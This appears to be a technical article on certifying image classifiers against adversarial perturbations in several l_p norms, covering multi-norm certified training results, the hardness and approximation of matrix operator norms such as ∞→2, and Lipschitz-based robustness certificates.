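The targets γ_1 and γ_∞ are the distances the designer wants, and λ_1 and λ_∞ set the weight of each norm in the penalty, which has no l_2 term. A hyperplane at half the target distance in l_1 adds half of λ_1 to the penalty, and one beyond both targets adds nothing.

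The sum includes all the decision hyperplanes but only the nearest region hyperplanes. The number of region hyperplanes included starts at 20% of the number of hidden units and falls to 5% during training. The certificate depends only on the nearest hyperplane, but Croce and Hein found that pushing many hyperplanes away enlarges the regions faster. Doing so also helps other verification methods, which work best when few units can switch on or off inside the ball. They later used the same geometry in E-AT, a form of adversarial training that doesn't provide certificates.

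### The 2019 results

Croce and Hein trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They chose ε_1 so that √(ε_1 ε_∞) was slightly above the l_2 radius they wanted to certify. On CIFAR-10, ε_1 = 2 and ε_∞ = 2/255 give 0.125, and they tested l_2 robustness at radius 0.1.

They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong under some perturbation in the l_1, l_2 or l_infinity ball. Attacks give a lower bound on this error. The upper bound is the share of images for which at least one of the three balls lacks a proof of safety. They proved safety with two existing verification methods instead of the hull formula, so the experiments show whether training in two norms makes a network verifiable in three, but not how tight the formula is.

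| Dataset | Error without attack | Robust error, lower bound | Robust error, upper bound | Lowest upper bound from any other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0% | 12.4% | 20.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.6% | 43.5% | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 16.0% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 98.0% |

The first three columns of percentages are for MMR-Universal. The ten other training methods included ordinary training, adversarial training and several kinds of certified training for a single norm. Their upper bound was 98% or higher in 37 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset.

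These figures compare the robustness Croce and Hein could prove for each network, which may be lower than its actual robustness. On CIFAR-10, attacks broke a network adversarially trained in l_infinity on 52.5% of images, against 63.8% for MMR-Universal. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but the verifiers could not certify it in all three norms on any image. Its error without any attack was also lower, at about 27% against 47% for MMR-Universal. The traffic-sign result is stronger, because MMR-Universal's proven upper bound on error, 52.4%, is below the error that attacks found for every other method except adversarial training in all three norms, which had 45.2%.

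In the single-norm results on MNIST, attacks and certificates give very different bounds on l_2 robust error. Croce and Hein tested three networks trained for certified l_infinity robustness, and at radius 0.1 their proven robust error was between 3.6% and 6.0%. In l_2 at radius 0.3, attacks found errors of only 2.4% to 5.2%, but the proven upper bound was 100% for all three networks. When Croce and Hein attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST network in l_2, every perturbation the attack produced lay inside the l_infinity ball of radius 0.1. An l_infinity certificate at that radius still doesn't cover the whole l_2 ball, which also contains a change of 0.3 to a single pixel. An l_2 certificate must rule out such changes even if no attack uses them. The l_infinity certificate alone guarantees robustness only up to l_2 radius 0.1.

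An upper bound of 100% means the verifier proved nothing, so these networks could still be quite robust in l_2. Croce and Hein note that their verification was tighter in l_infinity than in the other norms, because the more exact of their two methods was practical only there.

Adversarial training in a second norm did not provide a robustness guarantee in that norm. An MNIST network trained with the earlier regularizer in l_1 and adversarially in l_infinity had upper bounds on robust error of 15.7% in l_1 and 25.4% in l_2, but 100% in l_infinity. Training larger networks with MMR-Universal did not significantly improve results either.

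### Certified training for several norms since 2019

Later work has mostly addressed two norms at a time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) uses randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by the most common answer when random noise is added to it. Different noise distributions give certificates in different norms. The paper combines these certificates and introduces a training scheme for l_1 and l_2 together, which increases the average certified radius in both.

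*Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, which is closer to MMR-Universal because it certifies the network itself, without added noise. CURE trains for l_2 and l_infinity, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a network already certified in one norm. Jiang and colleagues start from the problem that a network with certified robustness in l_infinity may have none in l_2, and vice versa, as the MNIST networks showed. They call CURE the first framework for certified training in several norms, although MMR-Universal preceded it by five years.

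The journal version of the CURE paper, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2026), also reports better certified robustness to altered patches and to geometric changes such as rotations, none of which appeared in training. Most certified training still targets one norm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a network to have tighter certificates and to imitate an adversarially trained one. It considers only l_infinity and calls that choice standard in the field.

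## Operator norms from l_p to l_r and how they are bounded

A network multiplies an image by weight matrices, so a certificate often has to bound how much a perturbation of the image can change a layer's output. The convenient norm may differ between the image and the output. For example, the adversary might have an l_infinity budget at the input, while the rest of the certificate measures changes in l_2.

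For a matrix A with m rows and d columns, the operator norm from l_p to l_r is the most that A can stretch a vector:

‖A‖_{p→r} = max ‖Ax‖_r / ‖x‖_p over all x ≠ 0.

If a layer computes Ax + b, adding δ to its input changes its output by Aδ. The l_r norm of that change is at most ‖A‖_{p→r} ‖δ‖_p, and for any budget ε, some δ with ‖δ‖_p = ε reaches this bound. The conversion factors between norms are the values of ‖A‖_{p→r} when A is the identity matrix.

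*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses the operator norm to analyse classifiers that first project an image onto a few components with a matrix W. If the later layers change their scores by at most L per unit of l_2 change in their input, an l_p perturbation of size ε changes the scores by at most L‖W‖_{p→2} ε. For a deeper network, one can multiply such norms layer by layer. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) applies the same norm to the affine function that a ReLU network computes near an image. It proves that a form of l_p adversarial training is equivalent to penalising that function's operator norm.

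A robustness guarantee requires an upper bound on the operator norm. Any nonzero x gives a lower bound, ‖Ax‖_r/‖x‖_p, which proves that an adversary can move the layer's output at least that far per unit of l_p perturbation to the layer's input, but not that the label changes.

### The cases with a formula

When p = 1, the norm is the largest l_r norm of any column. The output Ax is the sum of the columns a_j, each multiplied by x_j, so by the triangle inequality

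‖Ax‖_r ≤ |x_1| ‖a_1‖_r + … + |x_d| ‖a_d‖_r ≤ ‖x‖_1 max_j ‖a_j‖_r.

A spike on the column with the largest norm gives equality.

When r = infinity, the norm of the output is its largest entry in absolute value. Each entry is the inner product of one row with x, and by Hölder's inequality, the largest absolute value of that product for ‖x‖_p = 1 is the row's l_{p*} norm. The operator norm is therefore the largest l_{p*} norm of any row.

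The 2→2 norm of A is its largest singular value. The squared length of Ax is x·(AᵀA)x, and its maximum over unit vectors x is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which is the square of that singular value.

The formulas for p = 1 and r = infinity are the same fact applied to A and to its transpose. Since ‖z‖_r is the largest value of y·z over all y with ‖y‖_{r*} ≤ 1, the operator norm is the largest value of y·Ax over ‖x‖_p ≤ 1 and ‖y‖_{r*} ≤ 1. But y·Ax = (Aᵀy)·x, and maximising this over x gives ‖Aᵀy‖_{p*}. Hence

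‖A‖_{p→r} = ‖Aᵀ‖_{r*→p*}.

In particular, the ∞→2 norm of a matrix is the 2→1 norm of its transpose.

According to Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023), in *Estimating the matrix p→q norm*, these three cases are the only ones that anyone can compute efficiently for general matrices. For the three usual norms they fill six of the nine places:

| Input norm | Output in l_1 | Output in l_2 | Output in l_infinity |
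|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | largest column l_1 norm | largest column l_2 norm | largest entry in absolute value |
| l_2 | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest row l_2 norm |
| l_infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest row l_1 norm |

NP-hard means that no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Why l_infinity to l_2 is hard

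The length ‖Ax‖_2 is a convex function of x, so its maximum over the cube of inputs with entries between −1 and 1 occurs at a corner. For CIFAR-10 inputs, which have 3,072 entries, the cube has 2^3072 corners. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) gives a short proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute this maximum for every matrix A unless P = NP.

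Computing the ∞→r norm is NP-hard for finite r because max-cut, a standard NP-hard problem, can be reduced to it. Any graph can be written as a matrix A with one column per node and one row per edge, where each row has +1 at one end of its edge, −1 at the other and zeros elsewhere. A corner x of the cube assigns +1 or −1 to every node, which divides the nodes into two groups. The entry of Ax for an edge is ±2 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise, so if c edges run between them, ‖Ax‖_r = 2c^(1/r). The ∞→r norm therefore gives the largest possible c, which is the solution to max-cut.

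For a triangle, any division leaves at least one of the three edges inside a group, so c is at most 2 and the ∞→2 norm is 2√2, or about 2.83.

Max-cut is also hard to approximate, so by the same construction, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the ∞→2 norm to within about 0.75% unless P = NP. Later work raised this threshold to 25%, which is exactly the accuracy of the best known method.

Matrices without negative entries are an exception. Their contributions cannot cancel, so the maximizing corner has +1 in every coordinate and ‖A‖_{∞→r} is the l_r norm of the row sums. *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) describes iterative algorithms for non-negative matrices when p ≥ r. But trained layers usually have weights of both signs, so a certificate must use an upper bound.

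### Factoring through a known norm

The cheapest bound converts the input to a norm for which A has a formula, applies A, and then converts the output:

‖A‖_{s→t} ≤ d^(max(0, 1/p − 1/s)) × ‖A‖_{p→r} × m^(max(0, 1/t − 1/r)).

The outer factors are the conversion factors from l_s to l_p in d dimensions and from l_r to l_t in m dimensions. Going from 2→2 to ∞→2 gives the version that robustness papers use most:

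‖A‖_{∞→2} ≤ √d ‖A‖_{2→2}.

The inequality can lose a factor of √d or nothing at all, as three d by d matrices show.

A d × d Hadamard matrix H has entries of +1 and −1 and mutually orthogonal rows. The smallest nontrivial one has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and one exists for d = 3,072. Every row has l_2 length √d, so H multiplies the l_2 length of every vector by √d, and its 2→2 norm is √d. A corner of the cube also has l_2 length √d, so H sends it to a vector of l_2 length d, and the factored bound is exact for H.

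The identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so its 2→2 norm is 1 and its ∞→2 norm is the conversion factor, √d. The bound is therefore exact again.

A matrix whose only non-zero entry is 1 has norm 1 for every choice of p and r, because its output depends on a single input coordinate and no input with ‖x‖_∞ ≤ 1 can produce an output longer than 1. The factored bound is √d, so it overestimates the norm by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3072, a guarantee based on this bound would be about 55 times too small.

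| Matrix | 2→2 norm | √d × 2→2 norm | Sum of column l_2 norms | True ∞→2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard | √d | d | d√d | d |
| Identity | 1 | √d | d | √d |
| One entry of 1 | 1 | √d | 1 | 1 |

Steunou and colleagues give another upper bound, the sum of column norms, which follows from the triangle inequality. It is exact for the matrix with one entry but √d times too large for the other two matrices, so it is worth computing both bounds and using the smaller.

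Schneider and Weinberger (1997) showed in *On matrices for which norm bounds are attained* when the factored bound is exact. For ∞→2, this happens exactly when a flat vector is among the inputs that the matrix stretches most in l_2. The condition holds for H and the identity, which stretch every vector equally, but not for the matrix with one nonzero entry, which stretches only a spike by the full amount.

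Exact equality is rare, but convolutions come close. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image. If the filter wraps around at the edges, the convolution turns a wave into a wave of the same frequency, and one of these waves is stretched as much as any input can be. With one colour channel, a wave whose values stay between −1 and 1 can have l_2 length at least √(d/2), so the ∞→2 norm is at least 71% of the factored bound, whatever the filter. With three input channels, the most stretched wave might use only one of them, which lowers the minimum to 41%. For such a layer, most of the √d is a real difference between l_infinity and l_2 adversaries that a tighter bound could not remove.

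The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A, is a lower bound on ‖A‖_{∞→2}. If each coordinate of x is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of ‖Ax‖_2² is ‖A‖_F², because the cross terms average to zero. At least one such x gives a value no smaller than the average, so ‖A‖_{∞→2} is at least ‖A‖_F. If ‖A‖_F is close to the upper bound √d ‖A‖_{2→2}, a tighter upper bound would be only slightly smaller.

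### Interpolating between two known norms

The Riesz–Thorin theorem bounds one operator norm by two others. Draw a square and place the p→r norm at the point (1/p, 1/r). If a point lies a fraction θ of the way along the straight line from (1/p_0, 1/r_0) to (1/p_1, 1/r_1), then for complex vectors

‖A‖_{p→r} ≤ ‖A‖_{p_0→r_0}^(1 − θ) × ‖A‖_{p_1→r_1}^θ.

The 2→2 norm lies halfway between 1→1 and ∞→∞, so the largest singular value is at most the geometric mean of the largest column l_1 norm and the largest row l_1 norm. For the triangle's matrix, both are 2, so the bound is 2, and the true value is √3, or about 1.73.

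The proof starts with the vectors x and y that maximise y·Ax for the intermediate norm. It then lets the sizes and phases of their entries depend on a complex number z whose real part runs from 0 to 1. The vectors have length 1 in the norms corresponding to p_0 and r_0 when the real part is 0, and in the norms corresponding to p_1 and r_1 when it is 1. The value of y·Ax is a smooth complex function of z, and the two known operator norms bound its size when the real part is 0 or 1. The three-lines theorem, which is related to the rule that such functions reach their maximum size on the boundary, then bounds the function for real parts in between, and so bounds the intermediate norm.

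Since the vectors at the edges are complex, the theorem requires norms over complex inputs, even when A is real. Image perturbations are real, and the complex norm can be larger than the norm over real inputs. Holtz and Karow (2004) prove in *Real and Complex Operator Norms* that for a real matrix the two norms are equal whenever p ≤ r, and that the complex norm is always at most twice the real one. The two norms differ for the Hadamard matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its real ∞→1 norm is 2, but the complex input (1, i) produces (1 + i, 1 − i), so its complex norm is 2√2.

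This difference can make interpolation fail for real norms. The norm from l_4 to l_{4/3} lies halfway between the ∞→1 and 2→2 norms. Interpolating between their real values, 2 and √2, would give a bound of 1.68, but the real input (1, 0.5) already achieves a ratio of 1.73. The complex values give a valid bound of 2. A guarantee based only on real norms therefore needs an extra factor of up to 2 when either endpoint has p larger than r.

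The more serious limitation for robustness is where the formulas lie in the square. The cases p = 1, r = infinity and 2→2 all satisfy p ≤ r, and so does every point on a line between two of them. **Interpolation between norms with formulas therefore reaches only pairs with p ≤ r, and never ∞→2.** (For these pairs, at least, real and complex norms agree.) To reach ∞→2 it has to use another norm on the same edge of the square, such as ∞→1:

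‖A‖_{∞→2} ≤ √(‖A‖_{∞→∞} × ‖A‖_{∞→1}).

This inequality also holds for real norms, because ‖z‖_2² ≤ ‖z‖_∞ ‖z‖_1 for every vector z. However, it replaces one NP-hard norm with another.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxation reaches the hard cases and comes with a limit on its error. Write M for AᵀA. The square of the ∞→2 norm is the largest value of

Σ_{i,j} M_ij x_i x_j, where every x_i is +1 or −1.

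We can replace each number x_i with a vector v_i of l_2 length 1, and each product x_i x_j with the inner product v_i·v_j. This may raise the maximum but cannot lower it, because +1 and −1 are still available as two opposite vectors. The new problem is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

For the triangle, the best choice is three vectors at 120 degrees to one another. Each edge then contributes ‖v_i − v_j‖² = 3, so the total is 9 and the bound is 3. The true norm is 2.83.

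Nesterov proved in 1998 that the relaxed maximum is at most π/2 times the true one. The proof turns the vectors v_i back into signs by drawing a random Gaussian vector g and setting x_i to the sign of g·v_i. The average of x_i x_j is then (2/π) arcsin(v_i·v_j). The power series of the arcsine, t + t³/6 + …, has no negative coefficients. Because M is positive semidefinite, meaning that Σ M_ij x_i x_j is never negative, the cubic and higher terms cannot lower the total. The random signs therefore achieve at least 2/π of the relaxed maximum on average, so at least one choice of signs does too.

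These are bounds on the squared norm. After taking square roots, the semidefinite bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.253, times the true value of ‖A‖_{∞→2}. The factored bound can be √d times the true value.

The dual form of the programme shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose some weights λ_1, …, λ_d satisfy

‖Ax‖_2² ≤ λ_1 x_1² + … + λ_d x_d² for every x.

At a corner every x_i² is 1, so ‖A‖_{∞→2}² is at most the sum of the weights. Setting every weight to ‖A‖_{2→2}² gives the factored bound. The semidefinite bound uses the valid weights with the smallest sum, so it is never looser. For the matrix with one non-zero entry, all the weight goes on the input which that entry multiplies, and the bound equals the exact norm. Any valid weights give a guaranteed bound, even if the solver stops before it finds the best ones.

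The relaxation's main limit is its size. It has about 4.7 million distinct inner products for a CIFAR-10 input and about 11 billion for an ImageNet input.

For ∞→1, the same approach maximises Σ A_ij y_i x_j over sign vectors x and y. The matrix A need not be positive semidefinite, so the higher terms of the arcsine can reduce the total, and the π/2 argument fails. Grothendieck's inequality still bounds the relaxed maximum by K_G times the true one, where K_G is a constant that does not depend on the size of A.

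Before rounding, Krivine's proof replaces the vectors with unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c u_i·v_j). The arcsine then cancels the sine, so the average product of signs is exactly (2c/π) u_i·v_j. Suitable unit vectors exist for c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881, which gives K_G ≤ π/(2c) ≈ 1.782. Davie and Reeds independently found a lower bound on K_G of about 1.677.

The exact value of the Grothendieck constant is unknown. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2 log(1+√2)) − 10^−5*, lowered Krivine's upper bound by 10^−5. Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound*, raised the lower bound for the first time since the 1980s, by 10^−12 according to *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026). *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (2026) has since added a new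 bound on each side. The improvements of 10^−5 and 10^−12 are too small to make a visible difference to a certificate.

### What is known about approximating the other norms

Whether a constant-factor approximation is possible depends largely on where p and r lie relative to 2. If p ≥ 2 ≥ r, the relaxation still applies, with an error factor of at most K_G. This covers all three NP-hard entries in the table of usual norms.

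*Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves a matching limit for some of these pairs. Let γ_t be the t-th root of the average of |g|^t, where g is a standard Gaussian variable. For p ≥ 2 ≥ r, approximating the norm within any factor smaller than 1/(γ_{p*} γ_r) is NP-hard. For ∞→2 that factor is √(π/2), so no polynomial-time method can improve on the guarantee of semidefinite relaxation unless P = NP. For ∞→1 it is π/2, or about 1.571, which leaves a gap between it and the larger K_G. Raghavendra and Steurer closed this gap under the Unique Games Conjecture, which is unproven. *Approximating Operator Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that comes within about 14% of the hardness factor for every pair with p ≥ 2 ≥ r.

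If p and r are on the same side of 2, the norm is much harder to approximate, except in the cases with formulas. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010), in *Approximating Matrix p-norms*, show that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for p ≥ r > 2. This includes p→p norms such as 4→4, for which Hendrickx and Olshevsky had shown that approximation to arbitrary precision is hard. The 2018 hardness paper extends the result to p < r with both above 2 or both below it. By duality, hardness for a pair above 2 implies hardness for the dual pair below 2.

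The norms from l_2 to l_r with r > 2 are less well understood. Barak and colleagues showed that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2→4 norm within a constant factor. The known algorithms have errors that grow as a small power of the matrix size. Steinberg's method solves semidefinite relaxations where p ≥ 2 ≥ r and interpolates to other pairs of p and r, with a worst-case error of order N^(25/128), where N is the larger of m and d.

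Guth and colleagues reduced that exponent from 0.195 to 0.172 with a method that needs no semidefinite programme. To estimate a 2→r norm, they measure how much the matrix stretches its top singular vector and each of its rows, and take the largest result. A row is nearly as good as the best input if the two line up well, and if the best input lines up with no row, no single output dominates and the singular vector gives a good estimate. For 2→4 the estimate is too small by a factor of at most 2^(1/3) m^(1/12), which is about 4 for a matrix with a million rows. Interpolation alone would give m^(1/8), or 5.6. Because the estimate is a lower bound, it has to be multiplied by the worst-case factor before it can be used in a robustness guarantee.

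*Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications* (2026) obtains an approximation factor of d^(1/4 − 1/(2r)) for the 2→r norm with even r ≥ 4. For the 2→4 norm this is d^(1/8), regardless of the number of rows m, so it is the smaller factor once m is well above d^(3/2).

### Gaussian matrices and Chevet's inequality

For a matrix with random entries, probability theory can predict the norm without any optimisation. Let G have m rows and d columns of independent standard Gaussian entries, let g and h be Gaussian vectors with d and m entries, and write I_d and I_m for the identity matrices. Chevet's inequality says

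E‖G‖_{p→r} ≤ ‖I_m‖_{2→r} E‖g‖_{p*} + ‖I_d‖_{p→2} E‖h‖_r,

where E is the average over the random draws. The two operator norms on the right are ordinary conversion factors. For ∞→2 they are 1 and √d. The average size of a Gaussian number is √(2/π), or 0.798, and the average l_2 length of h is at most √m, so

E‖G‖_{∞→2} ≤ 0.798 d + √(dm).

The proof compares two families of random numbers. The norm is the maximum of y·Gx over the corners x of the cube and all y of l_2 length 1. Compare y·Gx with the simpler quantity √d (h·y) + g·x. For two choices (x, y) and (x′, y′), the average squared difference between the simpler quantities exceeds that between the original ones by

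2(d − x·x′)(1 − y·y′),

which is never negative. By the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, the family with larger differences has the larger average maximum. The maximum of the simpler quantity is easy to find, because x and y no longer interact: it is √d ‖h‖_2 + ‖g‖_1.

Chevet's inequality bounds the 2→2 norm by √d + √m, which is close to the actual value for large matrices. The factored bound on the ∞→2 norm is therefore about d + √(dm). This differs from Chevet's bound on the ∞→2 norm only in the coefficient of d, so it is at most about 25% larger, whatever the shape of the matrix.

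The approximate figures for a CIFAR-10 input, with d = 3,072, are:

| Outputs m | Lower bound on the average ∞→2 norm | Chevet's bound | Factored bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,451 | 2,626 | 3,247 |
| 3,072 | 3,072 | 5,523 | 6,144 |
| 100,000 | 17,527 | 19,978 | 20,599 |

The lower bound for 10 outputs comes from fixing one direction y and choosing the best signs for x, which gives 0.798d on average. The other two lower bounds are Frobenius norms. For the square matrix, the factored bound is at most about twice the true value. An l_infinity adversary can move the output of such a layer at least 27 times as far as an l_2 adversary with the same radius, so a Gaussian layer behaves much more like a Hadamard matrix than a matrix with one non-zero entry.

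The ∞→2 norm of an individual matrix G is usually close to the average. Adding a matrix of Frobenius norm 1 to G changes this norm by at most √d, so by standard Gaussian concentration, the probability that it exceeds the average by more than 5√d is at most about four in a million. For d = 3,072, 5√d is 277, or about 5% of Chevet's bound for the square matrix.

Factoring gives a much looser bound for Gaussian matrices when the perturbation is measured in l_1 and the output in l_infinity. The conversion factors from 2→2 to 1→∞ are both 1, so the factored bound for the square matrix is about 111. The true norm is the largest entry, which is usually between 5 and 6, and Chevet's inequality gives a bound of about 8.4. A conversion factor of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a tight bound. The factored bound is loose here because the input that a Gaussian matrix stretches most in l_2 is spread over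 many coordinates, while the worst l_1 perturbation changes only one.

Chevet's inequality assumes independent Gaussian entries, which may describe a layer before training but not afterwards. Training can align the weights with a few directions or make them sparse, so a certificate for a trained network needs a bound computed from its actual weights. Sparsity can lower this bound considerably. Steunou and colleagues argue that zeroing many entries of a projection reduces its column norms and therefore the ∞→2 bound. *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan, 2020) treats the ∞→2 norm of a projection as a measure of sparsity. This norm ranges from 1 for a projection onto a single coordinate to √d for a projection onto a flat vector.

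## Lipschitz and margin certificates under a change of norm

Operator norms limit how far a perturbation can move a network's scores, and the label survives as long as that movement is smaller than the winning class's lead. Suppose a classifier gives x the label y, and let g(x) be the score of y minus the score of one rival class. This lead is the margin. The Lipschitz constant L_p is the largest change in g per unit of l_p change in the input, so

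|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L_p ‖δ‖_p.

The margin g(x) is the score of class y minus the score of a rival class, and L_p is a Lipschitz constant of g in the l_p norm. The rival's score stays below y's for any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p < g(x)/L_p, so this ratio is the certified l_p radius. With several rivals, the radius is the smallest of their ratios.

### The constant is a dual norm of the gradient

L_p equals the largest l_{p*} norm of the gradient ∇g over all inputs. Moving in a straight line from x to x + δ changes g by the average of ∇g·δ along the line. By Hölder's inequality, ∇g·δ is at most ‖∇g‖_{p*} ‖δ‖_p in absolute value, so L_p is at most the largest gradient norm. The two are equal because a tiny step in the direction that gives equality in Hölder's inequality changes g at the rate ‖∇g‖_{p*}. A ReLU network has no gradient where a unit switches but is affine everywhere else, so we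 can take the largest norm over its affine regions.

L_1 is thus the largest single entry of any gradient, L_2 the largest Euclidean length and L_∞ the largest sum of absolute entries. Since ‖∇g‖_2 ≤ ‖∇g‖_1 ≤ √d ‖∇g‖_2 at every point,

L_2 ≤ L_∞ ≤ √d L_2,

and a margin of m gives

m/(√d L_2) ≤ m/L_∞ ≤ m/L_2.

If both Lipschitz constants are exact, the certificate computed directly in l_infinity is at least as large as the l_2 certificate converted to l_infinity.

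The same dual norm applies to attacks. Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, to first order, an l_p adversary with budget ε can raise a differentiable loss by ε times the l_{p*} norm of its gradient. This is only an estimate because the gradient can change within the ball.

### Linear classifiers and the spread of the weights

For a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, so the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. The l_2 radius divided by the l_infinity radius is ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2. This ratio is √k if k weights have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, so it ranges from 1 to √d. For independent Gaussian weights it is about √(2d/π), or 0.8√d.

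If four linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 inputs each have an exact l_2 radius of 0.5, dividing that radius by √d gives each of them an l_infinity guarantee of 2.3/255.

| Weights | ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 | True l_infinity radius | Converted guarantee too small by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero weight | 1 | 127.5/255 | 55 times |
| Sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 6.7 | 19/255 | 8.3 times |
| Gaussian | 44 | 2.9/255 | 1.25 times |
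| All equal | 55 | 2.3/255 | exact |

The conversion therefore loses little when the weights are spread out, and most of the guarantee when they are concentrated.

*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) illustrates the difference with 19 by 19 images of Gaussian noise in which only the centre cell differs on average between the two classes. The ideal linear classifier uses only that cell, and an image at the average of its class is 4 away from the boundary in every norm. The paper allows an l_2 budget of 5.7, which is 0.3 × 19, because random noise of this length is hardly visible. An l_2 adversary can flip the label by putting the whole budget into the centre cell, but an l_infinity adversary with a budget of 0.3 can change that cell by only 0.3, which is far too little. If the same signal were spread evenly over all 361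 cells, the l_2 distance would still be 4, but the l_infinity distance would be 4/19, or about 0.21, and a budget of 0.3 would be enough.

Shi and Ding regard a large change to the centre cell as a genuine change of class, so they add a separate limit on movement along the direction that distinguishes the classes. When the signal is in one cell, an l_infinity limit already restricts that movement.

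### Layer products

Nobody can search all the gradients of a large network, so certificates usually use an upper bound on L_p. The simplest is a product of layer norms. A ReLU never changes its output by more than its input changes, so it can't lengthen a difference between two vectors in any l_p norm. Only the weight matrices can. For two layers,

‖W_2 (ReLU(W_1(x + δ) + b) − ReLU(W_1 x + b))‖_t ≤ ‖W_2‖_{r→t} ‖W_1‖_{p→r} ‖δ‖_p.

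The intermediate norm r can be any norm, as long as the first layer's output and the second layer's input use the same norm. An l_infinity certificate can therefore use ‖W_1‖_{∞→2} for the first layer and the largest singular value for every other layer.

Switching to l_2 early matters most in deep networks. If every layer is a d by d Hadamard matrix divided by √d, which preserves l_2 length, then each layer has a 2→2 norm of 1 but an ∞→∞ norm of √d. For three such layers on a CIFAR-10 input (d = 3,072), the ∞→∞ product is about 170,000, while the mixed product is 55 because it includes the factor √d only once. Converting an l_2 certificate at the end also gives a bound 3,072 times tighter than the ∞→∞ product here, although no converted certificate can be tighter than one that uses the exact L_∞.

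If we bound the first layer's ∞→2 norm by √d times its largest singular value, the mixed product gives exactly the converted l_2 certificate. Improving on plain conversion therefore requires a tighter bound on that norm.

A small network shows all of this in numbers. It has four inputs and two hidden units, and its margin is

g(x) = ReLU(4x_1) − ReLU(x_2 + x_3 + x_4).

When both units are on, the gradient is (4, −1, −1, −1), with l_1 norm 7 and l_2 norm √19. No other region has a larger one. The first layer has 2→2 norm 4, ∞→2 norm √(4² + 3²) = 5 and ∞→∞ norm 4. The output weights (1, −1) have l_2 norm √2 and l_1 norm 2. At x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) the margin is 1.4, which gives these certificates:

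| Perturbation norm | How L is bounded | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | largest gradient | 4.36 | 0.321 |
| l_2 | 2→2, then 2→2 | 5.66 | 0.247 |
| l_infinity | largest gradient | 7 | 0.200 |
| l_infinity | ∞→2, then 2→2 | 7.07 | 0.198 |
| l_infinity | ∞→∞, then ∞→∞ | 8 | 0.175 |
| l_infinity | l_2 product, converted by √4 | 11.3 | 0.124 |

The two certificates from the largest gradient are exact. In l_infinity, for instance, lowering x_1 by 0.2 and raising the other inputs by 0.2 brings the margin to zero. The mixed product gives a radius 1% smaller than the exact one, and the conversion gives one 38% smaller. The conversion loses more because it multiplies by √4, as though the first layer stretched all four inputs as much as x_1, the input it stretches most in l_2.

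The l_2 product is also loose, because the input direction that the first layer stretches most changes only one hidden unit, while the second layer is most sensitive to equal and opposite changes in both units. This looseness multiplies with depth, as does the looseness from ReLUs that are never active at the same time. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t, which has slope 1, but its layer product is √2 × √2 = 2. Composing ten copies still gives t, but the layer product is 2^10 = 1,024.

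A product bound also applies to all inputs. As Roth and colleagues point out, an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant around each class and changes sharply between classes. A global constant must be large enough to cover the sharp change, even if it happens far from any image, but a certificate of radius r needs only the gradients within distance r of the image.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the local operator norm

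Adversarial training penalises the size of those nearby gradients. Within one affine region, a ReLU network satisfies f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ, where f is the vector of scores and J is the matrix of their derivatives. An adversary who maximises the l_q length of this change over an l_p ball of radius ε in that region therefore achieves ε‖J‖_{p→q}. Training against that adversary adds a penalty proportional to ‖J‖_{p→q} at each training image.

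Roth and colleagues prove the equivalence for the usual iterative attack under three strict conditions. The whole l_p ball must lie inside the image's affine region. The attack must maximise the l_q distance between the clean and perturbed scores, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or infinity. Its step size must tend to infinity. Each step then multiplies the perturbation by J, then by Jᵀ, and rescales it. For p = q = 2, this is the standard power method for finding a largest singular value; for other pairs, the step also includes a nonlinear adjustment. For the NP-hard pairs, such as ∞→2, the iteration can fail to reach the true maximum. The theorem equates two training procedures, neither of which gives a certificate.

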